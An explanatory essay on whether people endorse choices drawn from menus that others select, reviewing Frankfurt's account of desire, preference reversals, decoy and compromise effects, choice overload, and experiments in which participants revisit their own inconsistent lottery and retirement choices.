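# Do people choose what they endorse when someone else selects the options?

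## What it means to endorse a choice made from a menu

People rarely choose from every option that exists. A letting agent shows a tenant a handful of flats, an employer offers a few pension funds, and a social media company's software determines which posts a user sees first. The options in front of a person are called a choice set or, more loosely, a menu. In the simplest economic models, the menu is taken as given and the person's choice is treated as evidence of what they want.

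That inference can fail in two ways. The person may pick an option other than the one they would stand by after thinking it over. Or the menu may change what they would stand by, and that influence needs explaining even if their pick matches their considered judgment perfectly. Evidence for one effect is not evidence for the other, and treating them as the same causes a good deal of confusion. The word "prefer" contributes to this confusion because it has several meanings.

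### Revealed, stated and endorsed preference

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person does, such as buying, clicking or staying. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices, which would have removed mental states from the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the simplest rule of inference, which is that X counts as at least as good as Y for a person if she chose X from a set that also contained Y. By this rule, a diner who orders soup from a menu of soup and salad reveals that soup is at least as good as salad for her, but reveals nothing about the fish that the kitchen left off.

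The inference also needs some consistency. The usual requirement, the weak axiom of revealed preference, is roughly that someone who picks X when Y is available should not pick Y over X on another occasion. People break this rule, sometimes for decent reasons. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a guest stays for tea when the alternative is going home, but goes home when the host offers tea or cocaine. The guest could have stayed for tea or gone home both times, but learned something about the host from the longer menu.

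A stated preference is what a person says she wants when somebody asks. Researchers need such statements because people have preferences over things they never get to choose between, such as which lottery prize to win. We can treat her answer as one more piece of behaviour, or as a report from the only person with direct access to her mind. Even as a report, it is evidence of what she endorses rather than proof, because she may have answered hastily or to please the questioner.

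An endorsed preference is one a person would stand by after reflecting on the options, with relevant information and no pressure. In 1989, the philosopher Richard Arneson described a demanding version, "ideally considered preferences", which are those a person would have after thorough deliberation, fully informed, calm, and making no errors of reasoning. Hardly anyone meets this standard when choosing something like a phone contract. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there is no easy way to work out someone's ideally considered preferences from her actual ones. If somebody else tries to work them out for her, paternalism is hard to avoid.

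### Wanting something, and wanting to want it

The best-known account of how a person can act on a desire without endorsing it comes from a 1971 article by the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Lecture notes from Pomona College set out his definitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's will is whichever first-order desire actually moves her to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A second-order volition is the narrower wish that a certain desire be the one that moves her to act. Frankfurt illustrates the difference with a doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' craving for a drug, so as to understand them, but does not want the craving to move him to take it.

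Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug, but he also wants not to want it, and he wants his desire to abstain to govern what he does. His desire for the drug is stronger, so he takes it. Frankfurt thinks this man can meaningfully say that the force moving him is not his own. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton" addict, who takes the drug without any view about which of his desires should prevail, and a willing addict, who is just as dependent and is delighted about it.

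An observer who sees all three men take the drug infers the same revealed preference for each of them, yet only the unwilling addict's action conflicts with what he endorses. No amount of data on drug-taking will distinguish the three, because they differ in what each man thinks of his own desire.

People can act on a desire they don't endorse without being addicted or otherwise compelled. In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown (2026) describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She wants to practise law enough to turn up every day, and she does the job properly, but on reflection she would rather be a painter.

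Frankfurt's account covers only part of the problem with menus, though. A tenant who takes a damp flat because the agent listed it first need not have a divided will; she may not have thought about damp. An account of endorsement has to cover inattention and missing information as well as inner conflict. Frankfurt also holds that a person acts freely when he acts on the will he wants to have, and that his moral responsibility doesn't depend on whether the alternatives were really open to him. That may well be right about responsibility, but it doesn't help us judge a menu, since a person can wholeheartedly endorse the best of three poor options.

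The Pomona College notes raise further difficulties. A person could also have views about her second-order desires, so it is unclear why the analysis should stop there. A first-order desire might sometimes be the more genuine one, as when somebody has learned to be ashamed of a harmless wish. Upbringing or an earlier menu can also shape higher-order desires, so harmony between the levels does not fully settle whether a person endorses her choice.

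### Reading a preference off a list, or building one

For convenience, we have so far written as if a person's considered ranking already existed and the only difficulty were finding out what it is. In the older view, found in standard theories of rational choice, each person does have a complete ranking of the options, free of cycles, and a choice reveals part of it. This view also requires what psychologists call invariance, meaning that the ranking should not depend on how someone describes the options or on the method used to ask about them.

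In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic reviews two decades of experiments in which invariance failed. He quotes Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler's story about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. The third umpire's view corresponds to preference construction, in which people often form a preference while choosing instead of consulting one they already hold.

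The central evidence is the preference reversal, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic demonstrated on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, among other places. A typical pair of bets, with chips worth 25 cents each, looked like this:

- The "P bet" gave an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24.
- The "$ bet" gave a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average (108/12 in each case). Participants first chose between them, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often. But 87% of those who chose the P bet put a higher price on the $ bet, which they had turned down.

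Economists disliked this result, and some tried to disprove it. David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments to address thirteen possible objections, but the reversals persisted. Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman later tested whether people's choices were circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), and found that this accounted for only 10% of the reversals. The other 90% came from a mismatch between choosing and pricing, mostly because people priced the long shot too high relative to their own choices. The favoured explanation is that naming a price in dollars draws attention to the dollars one might win. When the prizes were things like dinners or cinema passes, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

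This makes endorsement hard to measure. A researcher who took selling prices as the measure of what people endorse would conclude that 87% of the people who chose the P bet had chosen wrongly. A colleague who trusted the choices would conclude that the same people had got their prices wrong. Slovic calls a bet "overpriced" only to describe how the two answers differ, without treating the choice as the true preference.

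Slovic applies the construction view to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes or surgical treatments. A person who has ordered the same coffee for ten years may well have a settled preference. Two teams also eventually eliminated preference reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, though it is hard to say whether participants discovered what they wanted or just learned to be consistent. For unfamiliar options, it seems safer to think of an endorsed preference as the result of a fair process of reflection than as an existing preference hidden by distortions, because some researchers doubt that such a hidden preference exists.

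### Who makes the menu, and what it can cost

If people build their preferences partly from what they see, it matters who decides what they see. A curator is whoever or whatever selects, orders or highlights the options. A curated choice set is a menu that a person, firm or system has selected from a larger set of possible options. Choice architecture is the way the options appear to the chooser, including their order, number and description, and the default, which is the option a person gets by doing nothing. An active choice is a procedure with no default, so the person has to pick.

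The software that fills a social media feed curates on a very large scale. According to a standard description that Brown summarises, the system first removes or flags items that break the platform's rules. It then cuts the items available to a user, potentially millions, to about 500 that might plausibly interest her, scores each one based largely on predicted engagement (such as clicks, replies and viewing time), and finally adjusts the order, for instance so that one author does not fill the screen. The user then chooses what to read from the resulting feed.

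An example with invented numbers helps distinguish the possible outcomes. A tenant is looking for a flat, and four are available. The table shows how she would rate each out of 10 on reflection, with all the relevant facts. An assistant shows her only B, C and D and highlights C, and she takes it.

| Flat | Her rating on reflection | Does the assistant show it? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | No |
| B | 7 | Yes |
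| C | 5 | Yes, highlighted |
| D | 3 | Yes |

The selection gap is the difference between what she picks and the option on the menu that she most endorses. Here that is B minus C, or 7 − 5 = 2 points. The omission gap is the difference between the most endorsed option on the menu and the most endorsed option available anywhere: A minus B, or 9 − 7 = 2 points. In general, if *e* stands for her endorsed rating,

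selection gap = *e*(best on the menu) − *e*(pick)

omission gap = *e*(best anywhere) − *e*(best on the menu)

and the two add up to her whole shortfall, in this case 4 points.

A small change to the menu shows why the split matters. If the assistant had shown only C and D, she would still have ended up in C, 4 points short, but her selection gap would have been zero. She could truthfully have said that she picked the best flat she saw. A study that looks only at what people do with the menu in front of them would find nothing wrong.

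Subtracting ratings assumes that a point means the same everywhere on the scale. With only a ranking, we could still say that the tenant passed over B and never saw A, but not that the two losses were equal. The gaps also don't measure harm done by the assistant. If the tenant had searched the listings alone, she might have taken D, in which case the assistant did her some good while still leaving her well short of the best flat.

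A year later she rates C at 8. If her other ratings have not changed, C is now the best flat on the old menu, so the selection gap is zero and the omission gap is 9 − 8 = 1. The flat and the menu are the same, but the loss has fallen from 4 points to 1, so its size depends on which rating we use.

It depends on why her rating changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes preference changes caused by new beliefs from those caused by a change in basic evaluations. If she has discovered that the walls are thick, the 8 is a better-informed answer to the original question, and the 5 was a poor estimate of what she endorsed all along. If nothing about the flat has surprised her, but she has come to like small kitchens because she has one, that is a preference shift, a change in what a person endorses caused by the menu or by having chosen from it. The economists George Stigler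 and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable tastes plus changes in prices, incomes and information could explain most apparent changes of taste. The encyclopedia questions whether such models can cover every case, and living somewhere for a year seems a likely exception.

We can't tell from her two scores for C which of these stories is true. We also don't know how she would have rated A after a year there, since she might have grown fond of it too. A researcher would want to compare her with similar tenants who, by chance, got a different menu. Without that comparison, it is sensible to keep both ratings, with their dates. The earlier rating is a better standard for judging the assistant, because the assistant didn't influence it, while the later one is a better measure of how well the flat suits her now.

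### How researchers measure endorsement

Nobody can observe the rating "on reflection" in that table. Researchers use substitutes, and each can mislead in its own way.

- Ratings of items: people score each option separately. Scoring and choosing can give weight to different features, as pricing and choosing did in the casino, so a mismatch need not mean that the person chose badly.
- Revision of one's own choice: the researcher shows people their pick again and lets them change it. Some will stick to it to look consistent, others will take the offer as a hint that they erred, and no one can switch to an option that never appeared.
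- Active choice after experience: people live with an option for a while and then have to choose afresh, with no default. They now know one option far better than its rivals, and the experience may have changed their tastes along the way.
- Surveys of values: people say what matters to them in general. Such answers may favour whatever is easiest to justify; in an experiment that Slovic describes, 41% of participants chose cleaner air over a better computer and then put the higher cash value on the computer.
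- Later regret: the researcher asks whether people wish they had chosen differently. Regret follows bad luck as well as bad choices, and Slovic suggests that a strong rationale can protect a person from it, so its absence may show only that she had a good story ready.

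## Laboratory menus that change which option people pick

In a laboratory, an experimenter can change one item on a menu, keep the rest the same, and see what happens to people's picks. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, did this with an item that almost nobody wanted. They asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and television sets, and described every option with just two numbers. One set of beers looked like this, with quality scored out of 100:

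| Beer | Price of a six-pack | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 |
| Decoy | $1.80 | 40 |

The target is cheaper and the competitor is better, so the choice between them depends on how much the buyer cares about money. The decoy costs the same as the target and is worse, so there is no reason to buy it while the target is available. But the decoy is still cheaper than the competitor, so that beer doesn't beat it on both price and quality. The way such an item influences the choice between the other two is called the decoy effect, or the attraction effect.

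Students picked the decoys about 2% of the time, yet adding one raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average. Huber and colleagues moved the decoy so that each option in a pair was the target for some students, which rules out better products as the explanation.

The cause is less clear. One idea is that the 20-point quality gap between target and competitor looks smaller once a beer scoring 40 is on the list. Decoys that stretched the range this way raised the target's share by 13 points, compared with 4 points for decoys that only added an intermediate value on the target's stronger attribute (such as a beer at $2.20 with a quality of 50). If stretching were the whole explanation, a beer scoring 30 should have raised the target's share more than one scoring 40, but the more extreme decoys did no better.

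### Why a fixed ranking can't explain both menus

These results break a rule called regularity, which holds that adding an option to a menu cannot raise the chance that someone picks an option already on it. In symbols, if menu *A* is part of a larger menu *B*, then for every option *x* in *A*,

Pr(*x* from *A*) ≥ Pr(*x* from *B*)

This is a weak requirement. A new beer can take all its buyers from one rival and still meet it, as long as no existing beer gains buyers.

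Suppose 100 people choose between X and Y and split evenly. We then add a third option, a decoy that nobody picks, and 60 people choose X. If each person had a fixed ranking, anyone who put X first among the three options would also put it first among the two, so no more than 50 people could pick X from the longer menu. At least 10 people must therefore have picked Y from the shorter menu and X from the longer one. The same reasoning applies to percentages if two randomly assigned groups each see one menu, apart from sampling error.

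Ten is only the minimum number of people who switched, since 30 could have moved to X while 20 moved to Y. Huber and colleagues observed some of this switching when 93 of their students chose again two weeks later, without the decoys. The target's share fell only slightly, from 56% with the decoy to 53% without it, but students switched between the target and the competitor in 109 of the 552 choices, about a fifth. In 69 of those cases the student had chosen the target when the decoy was there, and in the other 40 the competitor. Some of the switching presumably happened because people answer differently on different days, so the imbalance between 69 and 40 is more informative than the total.

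Decoys can work without violating regularity. Heath and Chatterjee (1995), in *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, pooled earlier experiments and found that decoys consistently violated a stricter rule, that a new option should leave the ratio between two existing options' shares unchanged. They violated regularity only when they favoured the higher-quality brand. Castillo (2020) warns that researchers have used "attraction effect" for two different findings, only one of which violates regularity.

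The shares don't show which pick the 10 people endorse. Suppose one of them, on reflection, would rate X at 7 and Y at 5. The shorter menu left her with a selection gap of 2 points, and the decoy closed it. If she would instead rate X at 5 and Y at 7, the decoy opened a gap of 2 points. If she would rate both at 6, the decoy changed her pick, but neither menu left a gap. The experimenter sees the same switch from Y to X in all three cases. The decoy might also have changed her ratings, which would be a preference shift, and the shares can't show that either. To find out, someone would have to go back to her with both menus and ask which pick she stands by.

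### The pull of the middle option

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, argued that people who are unsure what they want tend to take the option they can best justify. A decoy provides a justification because the target beats it however one weighs price against quality. Simonson used the same idea to predict a new effect, the compromise effect. An option should be chosen more often when it becomes the middle one on a menu, because taking the middle spares people from deciding which attribute matters more.

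Simonson gave 372 students a set of choice problems. In one, they chose between a flat 11 miles away with a condition score of 90 and a flat 6 miles away with a score of 75. Some of them also saw a description of a third flat, 1 mile away with a score of 60, but could not choose it. The 6-mile flat got 50% of the choices when the third flat was not described and 66% when it was. Everyone could choose from the same two flats, so describing the third changed at least 16% of the picks.

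Another problem used five calculators, ranging from a model with 8 functions and a 1% chance of needing repair to one with 40 functions and a 9% chance. Each student saw three neighbouring models. The calculator with 16 functions won 48% of the choices when it was in the middle and 26% when it was at the end. Across all the products in the compromise test, an option's share was 17.5 points higher on average when it was the middle one. (The calculator menus don't test regularity, because neither menu contains the whole of the other.)

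Simonson also promised some students confidentiality and told others that the class would evaluate their choices by name and might ask them to explain. Among students promised confidentiality, 26% chose the cheaper of two beers when the decoy favoured the other beer, and 42% did when it favoured the cheaper one. Among students who expected to be evaluated, the figures were 11% and 44%. The compromise effect was nearly the same in both groups.

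The decoy influenced the students' choices more when they expected to explain themselves, perhaps because "this beer beats that one" is true whatever the listener's taste. That is a problem for measuring endorsement by asking people to give reasons. But the students expected to face a class, which adds social pressure, and private reflection may work differently.

People's need for good reasons probably doesn't fully explain decoy effects. *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists reports of these effects in hummingbirds, honeybees and slime moulds, which don't have to justify their choices to others. However, the same pattern might have different causes in different species.

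### Do decoys work outside a grid of numbers?

Most of the early experiments described products with grids of numbers, so it was unclear whether the results would hold for things people could see, touch or taste. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) tested this in a long series of studies. In one, people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, and some of them also tasted a watered-down grape version. If the earlier results held, adding the weak grape drink would lead more people to choose the normal one. Instead, the share choosing normal grape fell from 53% to 39%, a drop that just missed statistical significance.

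In their most informative experiments, Frederick and colleagues offered the same gambles in two formats. Participants chose between a 73% chance of winning $197 and a 28% chance of winning $516, and some were also offered a decoy, a 23% chance of winning $507. When the probabilities were written as numbers, the decoy doubled the share of participants choosing the $516 gamble, from 14% to 28%. When each probability was shown as the shaded part of a wheel, the share was 24% without the decoy and 26% with it. Across the series, they found a significant decoy effect in four of five purely numerical comparisons, in two of five that combined numbers with pictures or words, and in none of the 27 where people could experience or see at least one attribute, or read a verbal description of it.

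Frederick and colleagues also failed to reproduce some well-known results. In an earlier classroom study of magazine subscriptions, adding a print-only offer at the same price as print plus web raised the combined offer's share from 43% to 72%. When Frederick and colleagues gave picnickers the same choice, 26% chose the combined offer without the print-only offer present and 23% chose it with the print-only offer present.

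Yang and Lynn (2014) independently reached a similar conclusion in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*. They tried to produce the effect 91 times, across 23 product classes, and got a reliable effect 11 times. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions substantially reduced its size.

Huber, Payne and Puto replied that a decoy will do little to sway someone who already clearly prefers the target or the competitor, and that the effect arises when preferences are weak, for instance because the options are unfamiliar. This is a fair explanation for the Kool-Aid result, since most people know whether they like grape. It works less well for the gambles, because Frederick and colleagues randomly assigned participants to the two formats, so prior tastes should have been about the same in both. A better defence there might be that people find it harder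 to spot an inferior option when they have to compare slices of a wheel.

Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) quote this reply and treat it as a limit on the whole literature, which has studied only people close to indifferent between the options. This limit matters for the selection gap because someone who is truly indifferent between two beers is no worse off by her own standards when a decoy moves her from one to the other, however large the change in market share. But a person choosing her first pension fund may have no preference between two funds only because they are unfamiliar. She may strongly prefer one once she understands the charges, so the decoy could leave her much worse off.

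More recent evidence supports the attraction effect more than the 2014 papers did. Hasan and colleagues published a registered report, meaning that the journal reviewed their plan before they had results. They presented options such as flats in numbers and in graphs, and varied the layout and order. They found a robust attraction effect across the conditions, though its strength depended on the order of the options and on whether people saw numbers or graphs. They also cite experiments by Liu and Trueblood in which purely numerical menus produced no attraction effect and a weak effect in the opposite direction. So numbers seem neither necessary nor sufficient for the effect. According to *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025), results for shapes and other visual stimuli remain inconsistent, with some reversals when the stimuli are arranged in a triangle.

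*Context effects in consumer decision-making* (Lang, 2026) reviewed 460 tests of 15 menu effects from more than 40 years of marketing journals. Experiments have become more realistic, but many still ask about hypothetical purchases. The attraction and compromise effects have the strongest support of the 15 and have been shown in several real-world settings. It seems reasonable to expect a decoy to matter much more in a table of phone contracts, where the options are rows of unfamiliar numbers, than when choosing from a fruit bowl.

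### Changing the question and keeping the menu

A related problem occurs even when the options stay the same. In 1971, Lichtenstein and Slovic reported preference reversals, in which people chose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. Reversals also occur between ordinary goods, where the pull of a dollar prize can't explain them. O'Donnell (2019), in *Essays on the Expression and Measurement of Consumer Preferences*, describes 12 experiments in which people either chose between two items or stated the most they would pay for each. One item was fun, such as a chocolate bar, and the other was useful, such as a box of bin bags. People leaned towards the fun item when choosing and towards the useful one when naming prices, including in the two experiments where the answers had real consequences.

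O'Donnell attributes the difference largely to deliberation, since instructing people to deliberate before choosing brought their choices closer to their prices. If endorsement means what people stand by after reflection, this seems to favour the prices. But he thinks deliberation brings in other considerations, such as whether something is a good use of money, without changing the underlying preference. A person can sincerely believe that bin bags are the more sensible purchase and still, with a clear head, want the chocolate when offered one or the other. Deliberation may have led her to consider which purchase is more sensible instead of which item she wants.

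### When it makes sense for the menu to matter

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that a choice that depends on the menu need not be a fault in the chooser. A guest at dinner would like an apple, but politely takes nothing because only one is left in the bowl. Had there been two, she would have taken one. By the rules of revealed preference she is inconsistent, because she prefers nothing to an apple and then an apple to nothing. But both choices are deliberate, and she would defend them. Unlike the guest offered tea or cocaine in the same paper, she learns nothing new from the menu and is following a social rule that depends on what else is on offer.

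We can keep the fixed ranking by treating "the last apple" and "one of two apples" as different options, but we need an independent reason to think the difference matters to the chooser. Good manners provide that reason for the guest. Without this requirement, any change in the menu could create new options, and no set of choices would count as inconsistent.

Huber and colleagues considered such a case, in which a diner never orders the most expensive dish. Adding an even more expensive one makes him more likely to order the dish that used to be the most expensive. They argue that their own results don't depend on such rules, and it is hard to think of a principle that would make a $1.80 beer more desirable because a worse beer is offered at the same price.

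The compromise effect is less clear evidence of a selection gap. Someone who knows little about calculators might reasonably guess that the middle model suits an average user. Simonson tried to limit this inference by printing the range of each attribute across the whole market, such as 6 to 98 functions, so that students wouldn't have to guess it from the three models. They still favoured the middle one, but a student may have thought that a compromise was prudent under uncertainty. If he would say so on reflection, the menu influenced his choice without creating a selection gap.

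### Does a shorter menu help?

If extra options can sway people, perhaps a curator should show fewer. The best-known evidence for this comes from the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, in *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000). They set up a tasting stall in a Californian supermarket with either 24 or 6 jams. With 24 jams, 60% of passing shoppers stopped, but only 3% of those who stopped bought a jar. With 6 jams, 40% stopped, and 30% of those bought a jar. Multiplying these rates gives about 2 buyers per 100 passing shoppers for the larger display and 12 per 100 for the smaller.

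Buying jam is a poor measure of endorsement, since a shopper who walks away may already have enough jam. Another of their experiments came closer to measuring it. Students who chose a chocolate from a selection of 6 were more satisfied with it than those who chose from 30. When offered chocolates instead of cash as payment for taking part, 48% of the first group took the chocolates, compared with 12% of the second.

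Later studies often failed to find such effects. In 2010, Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with about 5,000 participants and found an average effect of almost exactly zero. But the results varied widely, with more options hurting in some experiments and helping in others. In 2015, Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman looked for explanations of this variation in 99 results. They found that large menus are more likely to cause trouble when the options are complex, the task is difficult, people are unsure of their preferences, or they are making a final choice instead of browsing.

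The two meta-analyses are easier to reconcile than they appear. If long menus help people who know what they want and burden those who don't, we would expect an average effect of zero. That average doesn't support shortening menus in general, but shortening them may still help where the choice is hard and people have little experience of it.

Even there, satisfaction is a poor measure of the omission gap, because a student who enjoys the best of 6 chocolates doesn't know what she would have thought of the other 24. Someone also has to decide which 6 she sees, so a shorter menu gives the curator more influence over what she ends up with.

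## Experiments that ask people to review their own choices

Economists have shown people conflicts among their earlier choices and asked which choices they stand by. They have mostly used choices between lotteries, because they can write exact rules for when two such choices conflict.

### Choosing the rules before the lotteries

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested 110 people, mostly undergraduates, at Ohio State University. They used six axioms, which are rules that standard theories say a rational person's choices should follow. One of them, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, says that if you choose a lottery from a set of three, you should still choose it when one of the other two is removed.

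In the first stage, participants saw each rule as a diagram in which coloured circles represented unknown lotteries, and decided whether to let the rule determine their choices. This decision could affect their earnings. If this axiom was drawn for payment, a participant who had adopted it would pick one of three lotteries, and the rule would then determine her choice between that lottery and one of the others. A participant who had rejected it would make both choices herself.

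People adopted the axioms about 85% of the time. To test whether they would agree to anything that looked official, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that anyone who chooses a lottery from three must reject it when choosing between it and one of the others. People adopted these control rules only about 10% of the time.

The second stage consisted of 33 lottery questions, many of them taken from earlier studies in which people had broken the axioms. One set of lotteries looked like this:

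| Lottery | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20% | $10 | $2.00 |
| Grey | 40% | $6 | $2.40 |
| White | 20% | $7 | $1.40 |

The white lottery is a decoy for the black one, with the same chance of winning but a smaller prize. Suppose a participant chooses black from all three lotteries, but chooses grey when white is removed. She has broken the axiom, because removing a lottery she didn't want changed her choice. People who had adopted an axiom still broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

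In the third stage, each participant saw the rule she had adopted next to the choices that broke it. The screen explained that the rule would have chosen differently. She could change her lottery choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything alone. Her original and revised decisions all had a chance of counting for payment. The table shows what people did:

| Response to a conflict | All six axioms (468 conflicts) | Irrelevant alternatives only (63) | Control rules (124) |
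|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the lottery choices to fit the rule | 47% | 78% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule and kept the choices | 13% | 2% | 35% |
| Left the conflict in place | 37% | 19% | 33% |
| Changed both, or changed choices but still broke the rule | 3% | 2% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck count a choice as a mistake if the person changes it after seeing what the axiom implies. By that standard, nearly half the conflicts with the axioms came from mistaken lottery choices. The 78% figure is the most useful for menus because it suggests that most people who learn that an extra option reversed their choice would rather it hadn't. But a participant could satisfy the axiom by taking black both times or grey both times, so the figure doesn't show whether the longer menu had opened or closed a selection gap.

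People were less willing to revise their choices to fit some of the other axioms. The most popular axiom, which 90% adopted, is to choose a lottery that offers a better chance of exceeding any given prize. Yet participants left 49% of their conflicts with it unresolved. This axiom involves comparing mixtures of prizes, and some people may not have understood why their choices broke it.

### One retirement plan in several frames

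In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) looked for conflicts without asking anyone to adopt a rule. They gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about how much money they could spend each year in retirement, and presented the same choices in seven formats, or frames. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students returned and repeated the experiment.

All the choices came from one decision tree. At 35, a saver chooses between a safe investment, A, and a risky one, B. If she takes B, there is an even chance that it does badly or well, and at 50 she has another choice to make. In one version, the yearly amounts were:

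- A pays $100,000.
- If B does badly, she can take C, which pays $72,000, or D, an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000.
- If B does well, she can take E, which pays $150,000, or F, an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000.

Two plans start with B and take D if things go badly, but one takes E if things go well and the other takes F. One frame showed the two stages of each plan. Another showed only the final chances, found by multiplying the chances along each branch. The plan with E gives a 50% chance of $150,000, a 25% chance of $108,000 and a 25% chance of $52,000. The plan with F gives a 25% chance of $225,000, a 50% chance of $108,000 (25% from each branch) and a 25% chance of $52,000. Each plan offers the same prospects in both frames, but 25% of participants chose one of these plans when they saw the stages, and 43% chose it when they saw only the final chances.

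Participants then reviewed their conflicting choices. In one kind of review, they saw two of their choices and said whether it made sense for them to differ. Those who said the choices should be the same could pick the one that better represented their preference, or change their minds and keep both or switch both. In the other kind, participants whose choices were circular could rank the plans or decline to. Each session included two rounds of each kind of review.

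Students who attended both sessions made their choices consistent in 46% of the conflicts between frames. These conflicts fell from 22.4% of possible cases to 8.4%. Where one frame showed stages and the other showed final chances, they fell from 26.1% to 8.9%. Circular choices fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. The median participant went from six conflicts between frames to one, out of a possible 19, but only a third of participants finished with none.

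### Do the revised choices settle down?

A person who reviews her choices could make them consistent within one session without getting closer to what she wants. She might settle on one ranking in the first session and a different one in the second. To test this, Benjamin and colleagues compared each student's choices across the two sessions. Of the choices students made before reviewing, 68.1% matched across sessions, compared with 72.2% of those they made after. Most students faced different amounts of money in the second session, which would lower both figures. But even among those who faced the same amounts, the share rose only from 72.5% to 77.7%.

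The reviews removed most of the conflicts within a session, but more than a fifth of the reviewed choices were different a few weeks later. The choices converged somewhat, though less than we would expect if people uncovered the same settled ranking in each review.

Benjamin and colleagues also estimated whether the reviews changed people's attitude to risk. They used a common formula in which the value of spending *c* a year is

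*u*(*c*) = *c*^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

where a higher γ (gamma) means a stronger dislike of risk. A saver with a γ of about 1.58 would be indifferent between a certain $100,000 and an even chance of $150,000 or $72,000. The students started out with a typical γ of about 0.67. At that level the gamble is worth about $106,000 to them, so they should take it. The estimate showed no systematic change over the reviews, while the variance of the random error in people's answers fell by about 70%.

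The students' actual choices shifted slightly towards the riskier options. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that people who really favour risk make errors that are mostly too cautious, so correcting those errors makes them look bolder even if their tastes stay the same. This is plausible, but the model assumes that each person has an underlying attitude to risk and treats every departure from it as error, so it can't be used as evidence that such an attitude exists. The students were also unusually willing to take risks, and older savers might react differently.

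### When there is no favourite to find

In both experiments, people had to choose before they could reconsider. Someone who likes two options equally still has to pick one, so her choices may look contradictory even though none of them goes against her preferences.

Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let people choose more than one option. The 138 participants saw 50 menus of two to four items, and each item was a pair of gift cards worth £20 in total. At the end, the computer drew one menu for each person. Someone who had ticked only some of the items on that menu could take one of them and keep a £2.40 bonus, or take an item she hadn't ticked and keep only £1.20. Someone who had ticked every item received one at random, so ticking everything was risky for anyone with a favourite.

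On menus with two items, participants ticked both 16% of the time. Gerasimou then looked at the 100 participants whose choices came closest to following a ranking, with ties allowed. For 83 of them, the best-fitting ranking contained at least one tie. The standard for inclusion was generous, since up to 15 of a person's 50 choices could contradict their ranking. On longer menus, participants could also put off the decision for free by ticking two items out of three, so some apparent ties may have been indecision.

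In *Choice, Deferral and Consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva, Gerasimou and colleagues (2014) studied indecision by letting some participants defer their choices. Participants considered 26 menus made up from five headsets. One group had to choose every time, while the other could select "I'm not choosing now". Deferring cost 50p or £1, depending on the experiment, if that menu was later drawn and the participant won a headset. About a third of those who could defer did so at least once. Of all those who could defer, 71% made choices that never contradicted each other, compared with 57% of those who had to choose.

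Part of that gap arises because people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. After Costa-Gomes and colleagues allowed for how often random choices would pass the same test, the gap shrank from 14 points to about 6. They also excluded 58 people who had deferred even when only one headset was on offer, and had no equivalent way to screen the group that couldn't defer. Still, the gap appeared mainly among indecisive people, as we would expect. Of those who scored as indecisive on a questionnaire, 76% were consistent when they could defer and 46% when they couldn't. Among the decisive, the figures were 71% and 69%.

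*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) argues that forced comparisons treat a choice as decisively endorsed even when the person was indifferent or torn. It cites an interview question about whether a kidney should go to a patient who would live 10 more years and has one dependant, or to a patient who would live 20 more years and has none. Someone who finds the two equally deserving has no selection gap whichever they pick, but someone who is torn between them may not have the two ratings that we would need to calculate a gap.

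### Is there a true preference under the errors?

These results bear on an objection by the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argue that much of behavioural economics treats inconsistent choices as errors, removes them, and takes what is left to be the person's real preferences. This assumes that the person has a consistent ranking underneath. They discuss a cafeteria where customers are more likely to take cake if it comes first on the counter. A customer could know all about the cake and the fruit, pay full attention, reason perfectly, and still want the cake more when it comes first, in which case reflection would have no error to correct.

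The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can usefully attribute such a ranking to people without claiming that it literally exists. According to Benjamin and colleagues, he sees a purified preference as an account of what matters most to a person, which she can accept or dispute.

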